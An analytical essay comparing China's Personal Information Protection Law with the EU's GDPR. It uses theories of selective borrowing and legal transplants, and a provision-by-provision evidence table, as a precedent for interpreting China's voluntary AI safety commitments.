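# China's Personal Information Protection Law and the GDPR as a precedent for reading Chinese AI safety commitments

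## The two privacy laws and the two sets of AI pledges

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is the country's first general law on personal data. It follows much of the structure and vocabulary of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but keeps supervision and the export of data under state direction. Scholars call this selective borrowing, meaning that the drafters deliberately took some parts of a foreign rule, changed or dropped others, and used the result for Chinese policy goals. In December 2024, three years after the law took effect, seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary AI safety pledges. These resemble the commitments that sixteen companies, only one of them Chinese, had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The PIPL is an earlier case of this kind of resemblance, and it has been in force for several years.

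### The GDPR and the PIPL

The GDPR governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in April 2016 as Regulation (EU) 2016/679, and it has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over the data that others hold about them, puts duties on the organisations that use the data, and leaves enforcement to independent authorities in each member state. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, which people can assert against public bodies as well as companies. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), amendments to the GDPR were still before the Council in June 2026, and the latest compromise had deleted three of the four main changes that the European Commission wanted. The 2016 text is the relevant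 one for the comparison with China because it was in force when the Chinese drafters did their work.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the yearly sessions of China's parliament, adopted the PIPL on 20 August 2021. The law took effect on 1 November, giving organisations about ten weeks to prepare, compared with two years for the GDPR. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, lists an unofficial draft by the scholars Zhang Xinbao and Ge Xin from October 2019 and official drafts from October 2020 and April 2021. The final text has 74 articles, quoted here from Creemers and Webster's (2021) translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 1 sets three aims: to protect "personal information rights and interests", to standardise the handling of personal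 information, and to promote its "rational use". Most of the duties fall on the "personal information handler", an organisation or individual that decides for itself why and how to handle the data. The law also applies to handlers abroad if they offer products or services to people in China or analyse those people's behaviour.

The PIPL is one of three laws at the core of Chinese data regulation, and the other two have purposes that the GDPR does not share. EU Cyber Direct's *Data Protection in China*, written soon after the PIPL passed, traces the history. In December 2012 the Standing Committee passed a resolution that made consent, necessity and legality the basis for collecting personal data online and required internet providers to cooperate in censorship. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 consolidated those principles, added a duty to keep certain personal data inside China, and extended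 that duty to a new and barely defined category of "important data". From then on Chinese data regulation had two branches, one meant to prevent harm to individuals and the other to protect national security and the public interest against threats from any kind of data.

The Cybersecurity Law left the details to the ministries, which failed to supply them for two years. EU Cyber Direct attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of the subject and partly to a turf battle between the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, since control over data protection promised larger budgets and more prestige. In 2018 the central leadership moved the matter back to the legislature, where it could control it more closely, and two laws followed in the summer of 2021. The PIPL deals mainly with the protection of individuals. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires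 all data, including industrial and financial data, to be classified by importance and sensitivity, with stricter inspections for the higher classes. EU Cyber Direct considered the Data Security Law new among the major digital powers, but the PIPL "very recognisable" to data protection lawyers anywhere. The PIPL is not only about individuals, however, since Article 10 forbids any handling of personal information that harms national security or the public interest.

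### The Chinese institutions

Four Chinese bodies appear repeatedly in the history of the law and the pledges, and they belong to two different parts of the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, leads enforcement of the PIPL. The translated law does not use this name. Article 60 makes the "State cybersecurity and informatization department", which is the CAC, responsible for planning and coordinating data protection, while other government departments supervise their own fields.

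The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, according to the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021). NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* names that office as one of the PIPL's two principal drafters, along with the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. The CAC therefore helped to write the law and now leads its enforcement.

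Accounts of the CAC's origin and position vary. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* begins its history in May 2011, with the State Internet Information Office. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* dates the CAC to 2014, when the Party set up a leading group on cyberspace above it; in 2018 the Party upgraded that group to the present commission. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) puts the CAC directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The other profiles do not support this as a formal line of command, but Lingua Sinica lists the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, as a deputy head of the Propaganda Department as well. On either account the regulator answers to the Party leadership, and it can act fast. On 2 July 2021, seven weeks before the PIPL passed, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, into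 the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had raised 4.4 billion dollars in New York two days earlier. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts that the CAC stopped DiDi from registering new users during the review.

The AI pledges came from the industrial side of the government. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is under the State Council, China's cabinet, has a think tank called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). MIIT also guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of companies and other organisations in the field. CAICT and the AIIA are hard to separate in practice, because CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general.

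Neither CAICT nor the AIIA can make law, but their work sometimes shapes it. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer (2025) writes that recommendations and a joint industry pledge produced in 2019 and 2020 by AIIA working groups under CAICT officials laid the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC, the internet regulator, issued those rules. A Chinese developer thus signs voluntary pledges in an alliance close to the industry ministry, and must file a model with the CAC before it can lawfully offer it to the public.

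### The two sets of pledges

Both sets of pledges grew out of concern about what the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI, might do or enable people to do. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. Because that standard rises as models improve, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2024 may not count two years later.

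The Seoul commitments came out of the second in a series of international AI summits. At the first, in Britain in November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks together with the United States, the EU and others. At the second, the hosts sought commitments from companies. On 21 May 2024 the UK and Republic of Korea governments published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and South Korea's Samsung Electronics. The commitments are voluntary. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu, a developer of large language models, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached others. Four more companies joined shortly before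 the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified the four as Nvidia, the American developer Magic AI, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

On 24 December 2024, seventeen companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA)'s *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the Chinese AI Safety Commitments for short. *AI Safety in China #19*, Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese AI policy and research, gives this date and calls the document the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken so far. The AIIA launched the commitments and CAICT announced them. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and a subsidiary of ByteDance, as well as two state-owned operators, China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom. All three Chinese companies on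 the Seoul list signed. The preamble presents the six commitments as industry self-regulation, and Concordia AI notes that they have no binding enforcement.

In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other members of the association released a second version of the commitments, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, to the December text and extends the sixth to the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

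### One word for safety and security

Between December and July the English title changed from "Safety" to "Security and Safety". Both versions of the Chinese title use the same word, *anquan* (安全), which can mean either, so the translator has to choose. CnAISDA's bilingual text translates it in three ways, none of them wrong. In the heading of the second commitment, *anquan* is translated first as "security and safety" and then as "safety" alone. In the third commitment, on training data, it is translated as "security".

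English-speaking specialists tend to distinguish AI safety from security. They use "safety" mostly for accidents, dangerous capabilities and the loss of human control over a system, and "security" for matters involving attackers or the interests of a state. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that in Chinese policy writing it can refer to extreme risks from AI, ordinary cybersecurity, or "content security", the control of politically sensitive material. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not settle the meaning. The PIPL uses the same word when it requires some companies to pass an *anquan* assessment before sending personal information abroad. Translators call this a "security assessment", so an English reader who meets "safety commitments" in the AI pledges cannot tell that the Chinese word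 is the same.

The meaning of *anquan* in the pledges is disputed. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argues that political security comes first. It cites a set of standards for generative AI, published in March 2025 after more than a year of preparation. The standards list 31 main risks for developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and ten of the seventeen signatories of the December pledges contributed to them. The standards show what the word means in the rules a Chinese model has to satisfy, but they are weaker evidence of what it means in the pledges, which are a separate document from a different body.

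Sheehan offers a case that points the other way. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, translated as "safety" in the official English version. The clause appears alongside measures on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while generative AI content is covered in a different section. He concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he finds it unclear which ones. Senior leaders had for years also used the word in the stock phrase that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", where he takes it to mean mainly national security and sovereign control. The leadership's use of *anquan* therefore has to be interpreted passage by passage.

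A translation cannot settle what the companies promised, and neither can the pledges' similarity to the Seoul text on its own. The PIPL shows that a Chinese document may share its concepts and much of its wording with a foreign model and still serve a different order of priorities once Chinese institutions apply it. But the PIPL is a statute with a regulator and penalties, while the pledges are voluntary promises by companies, several of which also signed the Seoul text. Even if China took the GDPR's form and kept its own aims, it is an open question whether its AI pledges should be read the same way.

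## What selective borrowing means

Selective borrowing occurs when drafters work from a foreign text and their own policy goals determine what they keep, change and drop. It is only one of several reasons laws can resemble each other. Drafters who adopt the whole text have simply copied it, and omissions caused by haste, a shortage of trained staff or a bad translation are not evidence of policy. Comparing texts and dates can often show whether drafters used a foreign model, but their reasons for leaving something out are much harder to establish.

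A law's borrowed form is the structure, concepts and wording that its drafters took from a foreign model. Its domestic substance is what the law does in its new setting: who supervises it, whom it binds, and which goals take priority when they conflict. Calling a law selectively borrowed means claiming that its drafters chose the form with the substance in mind.

### Other reasons why laws look alike

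In 1992 Colin Bennett compared the privacy laws of several Western countries and identified five plausible explanations for their convergence. Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels effect to gravity assists*, summarise them as technological determinism (new technology poses the same problems everywhere), emulation (one country adopts another's law), elite networking (experts form a policy community across borders), harmonisation (international organisations bring laws into line) and penetration (one state coerces another into conforming). Graham Greenleaf, a scholar of Asian privacy law, later added the economic force of multinational companies. Elite networking explains how laws spread more than why countries adopt them, and harmonisation can happen by agreement or under pressure, which leaves four accounts that compete with selective borrowing: parallel answers to a common problem, imitation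 of an admired model, alignment under market pressure, and pressure from another state.

The PIPL and the GDPR share details of scope and phrasing that Li and Chen consider too specific for coincidence. China and the EU do face some of the same technical problems, and countries in that position may arrive at similar rules independently. Any government with large databases, for instance, has to decide whether people may see and correct their own records. But if shared problems were the whole explanation, the laws should be most alike in their general principles and least alike in details that a drafter could have settled in many ways.

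Imitation of an admired model resembles selective borrowing and can produce the same text, but the drafters judge each provision by a different standard. An admirer takes whatever made the original good and leaves something out only reluctantly, for lack of money or expertise. A selective borrower takes what serves its own goals, and would drop an excellent provision that got in their way even if it had the means to adopt it. Bennett's term "emulation" covers both, so describing a law as emulation doesn't explain why the country copied.

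Market pressure works mainly through companies. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels Effect, distinguishes two forms of it. In the de facto form, foreign companies adopt EU rules while their home country's law stays the same. In the de jure form, foreign legislatures adopt rules like the EU's. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because companies that already follow European rules may press for similar rules at home to make access to the European market easier. Bradford gives three reasons why a country might pass a law like the GDPR: it wants data to flow freely to and from the EU, its international companies comply already, or it regards the GDPR as the "gold standard". The last reason is a form of imitation, so her de jure effect covers more than market pressure.

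Pressure from another state can be outright force, but it is usually milder. Christopher Kuner, writing on the EU's influence over internet regulation, includes "conditionality" as a form of pressure, where one side makes access depend on rules it alone has set. Erie and Lin (2025), in *The Travels and Travails of Chinese Law in Inter-Asia*, draw finer distinctions for the laws China now offers countries such as Cambodia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. China does not impose its law by military force, but it does use its weight as an investor and lender, which they call economic coercion. Some governments are also drawn to Chinese law as an alternative to what the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank recommend, which they call inducement. The less a recipient would have lost by refusing, the more sense it makes to call its borrowing a choice.

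### Why the Brussels Effect explains the PIPL poorly

On paper, the PIPL's likeness to the GDPR looks like a case of the de jure Brussels Effect. Guarini Global's *China’s Influence in Global Data Governance Explained*, written while the PIPL was still a draft, described China as "sometimes following in the GDPR's footsteps" but warned against overstating the effects of such parallels. Li and Chen accept that the influence is real but argue that the usual reasons for following Brussels are weak or absent in China.

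One such reason is the prospect of an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for data to move there freely from the EU. For many governments this would be a good reason to copy the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled, in two cases about the United States, that the assessment must consider the foreign government's powers to access data. Given the extent of digital surveillance in China, Li and Chen think it unrealistic to read the PIPL as an attempt to win such a decision. They also find no meaningful discussion of the possibility on either side.

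China also had less to gain from data trade. Li and Chen cite Eurostat figures for 2021, when the EU had a deficit in information services of 563.6 million euros with the United States and a surplus of 2.7 million euros with China. They conclude that China, unlike the United States, is not a major exporter of digital services to the EU. The figures support this less than they seem to, because a balance can be small even when flows in both directions are large. The 2020 agreement between the EU and China is better evidence, because it dealt mainly with manufacturing, and Li and Chen see no sign that China was seeking a deal on digital services.

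Company practice usually influences national law through lobbying by multinationals, and that link was weak too. Google and Facebook had left the Chinese market, while the Chinese technology companies expanding into Europe remained under tight state control at home. The GDPR itself also put little pressure on Chinese companies. The main exception was TikTok, which the Irish regulator fined 345 million euros in 2023. Another case against TikTok, over data transfers out of Europe, was pending when Li and Chen wrote. This part of their argument could soon be out of date, since more enforcement against Chinese companies would strengthen the de facto effect, though it could not change the legislature's motives in 2021.

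Li and Chen's remaining reason is ideological. They argue that a government committed to cyber sovereignty, and often at odds with Europe, is unlikely to have regarded European law as best practice. Cyber sovereignty is the doctrine that a state controls the networks, data and online activity within its territory. It entered Chinese policy in 2010, and China announced it officially at the World Internet Conference in 2014. Chinese scholars cited EU law in their proposals for legislation, but they also cited the American approach, and these citations don't explain why the leadership took their advice.

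This argument is the weakest of the four, since a government can reject foreign authority and still think a foreign law is well made. Li and Chen nearly concede this. After calling the appeal to Europe's prestige "especially weak" for China, they later write that the EU model won out over the alternatives mainly because of its "ideational power or regulatory capacity". The two statements are compatible only if prestige was useful to the drafters but was not their motive, in that a law resembling the GDPR was easier to justify, whatever they thought of European values.

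Li and Chen also differ less from Bradford than the contrast between their theories suggests. Before the PIPL passed, she doubted that a de jure effect on paper would mean much in China, where the state uses data for social control. Li and Chen add an explanation of why China wanted its law to resemble the GDPR on paper at all.

### Gravity assist

Li and Chen compare China's use of the GDPR to a gravity assist, in which a spacecraft passes close to a planet and uses its gravity to gain speed or change course on the way to somewhere else. In their theory, a country moves close to a more powerful legal regime to overcome obstacles at home while pursuing a different policy goal. For China, the regime is the GDPR and the goal is cyber sovereignty. The theory has three hypotheses, about the past, present and future of the Chinese law.

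Both domestic and foreign law shape a country's data protection law. In China, the domestic influences came first. For about two decades up to 2009, the law treated privacy as a branch of defamation, so a person whose privacy had been invaded could get protection only by showing damage to reputation. The Tort Liability Law of 2009 separated the two. In the same year, and again in 2015, amendments to the Criminal Law made it an offence to sell or illegally obtain personal information in serious cases. Consumer law adopted the consent requirement from the legislature's 2012 resolution. By then many expected a general data protection law, but the leadership gave priority to the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. The Civil Code of 2020 recognised personal information as a protected interest, after scholars disputed whether it should be a right.

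Legal scholars also drafted bills, which were the main route by which European ideas reached the legislature. Zhou Hanhua led work on a bill that a State Council office commissioned in 2005. It followed EU principles in part but had separate rules for public bodies and private companies. A 2017 bill led by the legislator Wu Xiaoling went further towards European-style rights and recognised an individual's right to decide over their own information. Zhang Xinbao's 2019 draft concentrated on institutions and proposed expert committees and other new bodies, many of which the final law left out. If the hypothesis is right, the PIPL should contain elements of these older Chinese laws and drafts, particularly where it departs from the GDPR. If European influence were the whole explanation, there would be no reason to expect a pattern in the departures.

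**Strategic acceleration.** A country that legislates late can move faster by using an established foreign law. This saves drafting work, because others have already tested the concepts, and it adds legitimacy, because the result looks like accepted international practice. Li and Chen call this stage selective borrowing. They expect the law to follow European rules most closely where those rules are compatible with the state's goals, and to change them where the two conflict. Instead of openly contradicting a detailed European provision, the drafters could shorten it or word it vaguely, leaving officials to decide later what it means. This is roughly what Li and Chen call "reverse-detailing", and they regard it as deliberate.

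**Asteroid capture.** Li and Chen predict that cyber sovereignty will draw in the PIPL and hold it permanently, as a large body captures a passing asteroid. The likeness to the GDPR would then be temporary. The texts might stay similar, and the two systems might still agree on broad principles, but regulators and courts would increasingly interpret and enforce the Chinese law according to the state's political and economic priorities. This forecast can be tested against the enforcement record since 2021.

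The hypotheses can fail separately. Strategic acceleration could correctly describe how the law came about even if asteroid capture turns out wrong, for example because companies, courts and citizens become attached to rights that the drafters included for appearance. The definition of selective borrowing used here depends only on what the drafters took, changed and intended, not on whether the forecast comes true.

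### Whether a rule keeps its meaning when it moves

Lawyers were arguing about borrowed rules long before the GDPR. Graziadei, in a history of the subject, recounts that the International Academy of Comparative Law devoted a section of its 1970 congress to the worldwide reception of foreign law. Four years later, Alan Watson's book *Legal Transplants* made the theme central to comparative law. Watson, a legal historian, drew mostly on private law, such as property and contract law, to show that rules had moved constantly between societies with very different economies and cultures. He concluded that borrowing was the main source of legal change. In his view, lawyers borrow because they have to argue from authority, so they would rather adopt an existing foreign rule than invent one to suit social conditions.

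Others doubted that every rule moves so easily. Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, arranged legal institutions along a spectrum, as Teubner (1998) describes in *Legal Irritants*. At the mechanical end are rules that a country can fit into its own system almost like a carburettor into an engine. At the organic end are rules so bound up with their surroundings that transfer is very difficult or impossible. Kahn-Freund thought the most important part of those surroundings was the distribution of political power, and he criticised Britain's import of American rules on collective labour law for this reason.

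On Kahn-Freund's spectrum, a definition of personal data or a duty to report a leak should be easy to transplant, but an independent authority that can overrule a ministry should not take hold easily in a state where the ruling party controls every institution. Li and Chen describe roughly this pattern. Kahn-Freund's reasoning could explain it even if nobody planned it, since a legislature might sincerely try to import the whole GDPR and find that only the mechanical parts worked. Selective borrowing is a stronger claim because it attributes the pattern to a decision.

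Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’*, rejected the idea of a legal transplant altogether. He argued that a rule consists of its words and the meaning that a legal culture gives them. Another country can copy the words, but the meaning "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another", so that country ends up with a different rule.

Watson and Legrand disagreed less than this suggests, because they used the word "transplant" for different things. Watson also held that a rule changes when it enters a new system. He thought countries borrowed rules, concepts and institutions that could be written down, not the spirit of the foreign law. Legrand's stronger position is less useful for studying the PIPL. If no borrowed rule ever keeps its meaning, a change of meaning in China is no evidence about Chinese policy in particular. Teubner also raises the difficulty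 that Western countries have often adopted each other's institutions quickly and without much trouble.

Teubner proposes the term "legal irritant" instead of "transplant". He argues that a foreign rule disturbs the arrangements around it, rather than being rejected or absorbed, and that both the rule and the domestic law change as a result. How much they change depends on how closely the rule is tied to another part of society, which may be politics, as Kahn-Freund thought, but may equally be the economy, technology or medicine.

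He tested this on a single clause. In 1993 the EU adopted a directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, and British regulations of 1994 copied its central clause almost word for word. The clause makes a contract term unfair if it violates good faith and heavily disadvantages the consumer. German lawyers had worked with a general principle of good faith, *Treu und Glauben*, since their civil code of 1900. Over the twentieth century German judges and professors had developed it into an elaborate system that let courts add duties to a contract, limit the use of contractual rights, and even rewrite a contract when circumstances changed fundamentally. English judges, by contrast, had refused in 1992 to recognise a duty to negotiate in good faith, calling it "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

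*The concept of good faith*, a chapter on European private law, observes that English lawyers often speak of "acting in bad faith" where most of their continental colleagues would say "acting contrary to good faith". Continental lawyers often regard good faith as the highest norm of contract law. Teubner expected that English judges would neither ignore the new clause nor adopt the German system, but would develop a looser doctrine of their own from the facts of familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant or carrier and shipper. He was writing less than four years after the regulations, so this was a forecast and not a finding about decided cases. *Good faith, the common law and the CISG* reports a similar tension in the United Nations convention on international sales, whose drafters worked out a compromise in 1980 between civil lawyers, who favour general clauses, and common lawyers,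 who fear that such clauses make the law uncertain.

The British clause is a hard case for selective borrowing because it has almost everything Li and Chen look for, including foreign wording and an expected domestic meaning, but Britain did not select it for its own purposes. As a member state, Britain had to carry out the directive. If its courts read the words differently from German courts, the cause is their training and habits. A difference in meaning after a transfer is therefore not enough to show selective borrowing. For the PIPL, this means separating what the drafters changed in 2020 and 2021 from how judges and officials have since interpreted the wording. Deliberate vagueness would connect the two, since a drafter who expects officials to interpret a clause in the state's favour has no need to alter it, but there must be evidence that the vagueness was deliberate.

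Chinese and EU law both define personal data by reference to an "identified or identifiable" person, and courts in both systems have had to decide whether a vehicle's identification number meets that definition. Li and Chen compare a 2021 case before the Guangzhou Internet Court with a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Both courts concluded that the number is not personal data in principle. The Guangzhou court reasoned that the number alone was unlikely to identify anyone and that combining it with other data would be difficult in practice. The European court applied the broader test of whether someone is reasonably likely to have the means of identifying the person. Because their reasoning differed, the two courts might well disagree about some other kind of data. A single example gives little support to either Legrand's position or Watson's. The state also had little at stake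 in this dispute, and a case in which it had more at stake would be more informative.

### What would count against selective borrowing

Any Chinese law can seem to confirm the theory of selective borrowing, because likeness to the GDPR counts as borrowing and difference counts as selection. In March 2024, for example, the CAC relaxed some of its rules on sending data abroad, which brought Chinese practice slightly closer to Europe's. This might have counted against a forecast of growing divergence, but Li and Chen call it another "vivid example of selective alignment", because looser rules suited China's diplomacy and its need for economic recovery. They may be right about the motives, but tighter rules would also have fit the theory, as evidence of the pull of cyber sovereignty. Security, growth and diplomacy are such broad goals that one of them will fit almost any change of policy.

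The theory is worth keeping only if its supporters specify in advance where the similarities between the two laws should end. Li and Chen begin to do this when they observe that none of the main similarities conflicts with the Chinese state's national security interests. Their view would be weakened if the authorities obeyed a provision taken from the GDPR that limited the state in a matter it cares about, for example if a judgment prevented a security agency from using personal data. The PIPL's text applies to state bodies, but Li and Chen reply that legal actions against public bodies are infrequent, so the theory has to be tested against how the law is applied in practice.

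Evidence about the drafting could also count against the theory. If internal records showed that the legislature dropped European provisions because time ran out, or because ministries could not agree on who would apply them, the omissions would not reflect the purpose the theory attributes to them. Li and Chen acknowledge that public access to the legislative documents is restricted and that they had to piece the history together from scattered material. They therefore infer the drafters' intentions largely from the finished law. That inference is reasonable, but it would be circular to then use those intentions to explain the law's pattern.

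A comparison with other countries would avoid this circular reasoning. Many countries have drawn on the GDPR in writing their own laws, and some of them have no doctrine of cyber sovereignty and no ruling party above the law. If those countries left out or weakened the same provisions as China, the more likely explanation would be something they share with China, such as the cost of running an independent regulator. If only China and states with similar political systems made these omissions, the case for selection would be much stronger.

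The forecast of asteroid capture also needs a deadline. Li and Chen place the capture in the "mid and long terms", so defenders can always answer evidence of continued likeness by saying that more time is needed. A fair test would set a date and a measure. For instance, it could examine how closely Chinese courts and regulators follow European readings of the shared terms in 2031, ten years after the law took effect. If they had moved closer to those readings by then, including in cases where the state had an interest in the outcome, the forecast would have failed.

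## What the Chinese law took from the GDPR

The PIPL does not identify which of its clauses came from Europe, so the case for borrowing rests mostly on wording and dates. Li and Chen give a test for borrowing in a footnote on the law's reach over companies abroad, and it can be applied to other provisions too. A shared feature is evidence of borrowing if it was unique to the foreign model, had no precedent in earlier Chinese law, and appeared in China after it appeared in the model. If the feature also occurs in older international texts, both laws may have taken it from there. If earlier Chinese laws already contained it, the drafters may have kept it from those.

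### The extraterritorial clause

Article 3 of the PIPL covers the handling of personal information inside China. It also covers handling abroad when the purpose is to provide products or services to people in China, when the handler is analysing or assessing the behaviour of people in China, or when another law or administrative regulation extends the PIPL to it. Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there.

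This pair of criteria was unique to the European text. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced, had covered foreign organisations through their use of equipment located in a member state. Li and Chen trace the new wording to the European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR. It first appeared in China eight years later, in the first official draft of October 2020, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法(草案)*, and they found nothing similar in earlier Chinese legislation. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the earlier Cybersecurity Law and related rules had mainly covered domestic network operators. The clause therefore meets all three conditions of the test.

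The Chinese drafters copied only part of the European article. Its first paragraph applies the GDPR to organisations with an establishment in the EU, wherever they process the data, while the PIPL's basic criterion is where the handling takes place. The drafters also wrote "analyse or assess" instead of "monitor". Their third situation has no European counterpart and allows the state to extend the law's reach later without amending it. The US-China Business Council's *美中贸易全国委员会关于《中华人民共和国个人信息保护法（草案）》的反馈意见*, comments on behalf of more than 220 member companies, objected that this third situation made it hard for businesses to estimate what compliance would involve.

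When Liu Junchen, a deputy head of the Legislative Affairs Commission, introduced the first draft to the National People's Congress Standing Committee, he said that the extraterritorial clause drew on the practice of other countries and regions. He did not name them, but earlier in the speech he had mentioned the OECD, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and the EU as sources of privacy rules since the 1970s, and had counted more than 140 countries and regions with laws of their own. The speech is printed in the official gazette text, the Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021). It confirms that the clause had a foreign model, and the clause's wording points to the GDPR. The drafters may still have taken the clause from another country's law, because by 2020 other countries had passed laws modelled on the GDPR.

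### Stronger and weaker evidence

Data portability, the right to have one's data moved from one company to another, is also strong evidence of borrowing. The right was new in the GDPR, and the first Chinese draft did not include it. On 17 August 2021, three days before the PIPL passed, the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee recommended adding it, explaining that some legislators, officials, experts and members of the public had suggested drawing on other countries' legislation. The Chinese version is much shorter. Article 20 of the GDPR specifies which data the right covers and in what format people should receive them, while Article 45 of the PIPL grants the right only where a request meets conditions set by the CAC. This fits what Li and Chen call reverse-detailing.

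The drafting history of the right to withdraw consent is less obvious evidence of borrowing, but almost as strong. The first draft stated the right in one sentence. In April 2021 the committee proposed adding that handlers must provide a convenient way to withdraw and that withdrawal does not affect the validity of earlier processing. Article 7(3) of the GDPR contains close equivalents of both rules. The committee attributed its changes to comments from legislators, local governments, experts, companies and the public, and did not mention Europe. Even so, the committee is unlikely to have added the same two minor rules to the same right independently.

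The two laws also treat shared responsibility for data similarly. When two organisations jointly decide why and how to use someone's data, both laws require them to agree on who does what, and both still let the person exercise their rights against either one. Li and Chen find that Article 20 of the PIPL mirrors Article 26 of the GDPR in its definition and legal consequences.

The impact assessment requirement is moderate evidence that the PIPL's drafters borrowed from the GDPR. Both laws require organisations to assess certain uses of data before they begin. The first Chinese draft used the term "risk assessment", but the final law uses "personal information protection impact assessment", which is very close to the GDPR's "data protection impact assessment". The drafters probably borrowed the name, but the requirement itself may not have come from the GDPR, because regulators in many fields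 require companies to assess risks in advance. The lists of what needs assessing also overlap only in part. Both include some automated decisions and some uses of sensitive data, but the PIPL adds every transfer of personal information abroad.

Fines based on turnover are also inconclusive evidence that the PIPL borrowed from the GDPR. *《个人信息保护法（草案）》浅析*, Duan, Cai and Hu's analysis of the first draft for a Chinese law firm, lists these fines among the features that drew on foreign laws such as the GDPR, as does a commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal articles. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the PIPL up to 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. But China's Anti-Monopoly Law had based fines on a percentage of turnover since 2008. The drafters therefore already had a domestic model, though they may have followed the GDPR in applying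 it to personal data.

Many of the general principles are weak evidence of borrowing from the GDPR because they are older than it. Purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation should use data only for the purposes for which it collected them, goes back to the OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 and the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981. So does the accuracy principle, and its drafting history makes a European source no more likely. The first draft required data to be accurate and up to date, much like the GDPR, but the final Article 8 refers to the "quality" of personal information and to harm from inaccurate or incomplete data, which is closer to the OECD's "data quality" principle. The drafters may have used the GDPR for both principles, but the text would look the same if they had used the older documents.

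The PIPL's drafters very probably took its definition of personal information from abroad, but nothing in the wording shows that they took it from the GDPR. According to Duan and colleagues, the Cybersecurity Law and the Civil Code defined personal information by whether it could identify a person. The PIPL draft added information that merely relates to someone already identified, so the wider definition was new to Chinese statutes. The phrase "identified or identifiable" appears in the GDPR, but also in the OECD guidelines and Convention 108.

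The table pairs the main provisions and grades each as evidence that the PIPL borrowed from the GDPR in particular.

| Feature | PIPL | GDPR | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach over organisations abroad | Art. 3 | Art. 3(2) | Strong | New in the EU in 2012 and in China in 2020 |
| Data portability | Art. 45 | Art. 20 | Strong | New in the GDPR; the committee cited foreign legislation |
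| Withdrawal of consent | Art. 15 | Art. 7(3) | Strong | The same two minor rules accompany the right |
| Joint responsibility | Art. 20 | Art. 26 | Strong | Same definition and safeguard for the individual |
| Impact assessment | Arts. 55–56 | Art. 35 | Middling | Similar name, partly different triggers |
| Fines based on turnover | Art. 66 | Art. 83 | Middling | Chinese competition law already used the method |
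| Correction, deletion and breach notices | Arts. 46, 47, 57 | Arts. 16, 17, 33–34 | Weak | Already in the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 |
| Parental consent | Art. 31 | Art. 8 | Weak | Earlier American and Chinese rules |
| Definition of personal data | Art. 4 | Art. 4(1) | Weak | Same phrase in the texts of 1980 and 1981 |
| Purpose limitation | Art. 6 | Art. 5(1)(b) | Weak | In the texts of 1980 and 1981 |
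| Accuracy | Art. 8 | Art. 5(1)(d) | Weak | In the texts of 1980 and 1981 |
| Exemption for household use | Art. 72 | Art. 2(2)(c) | Weak | Goes back to a Swedish law of 1982 |

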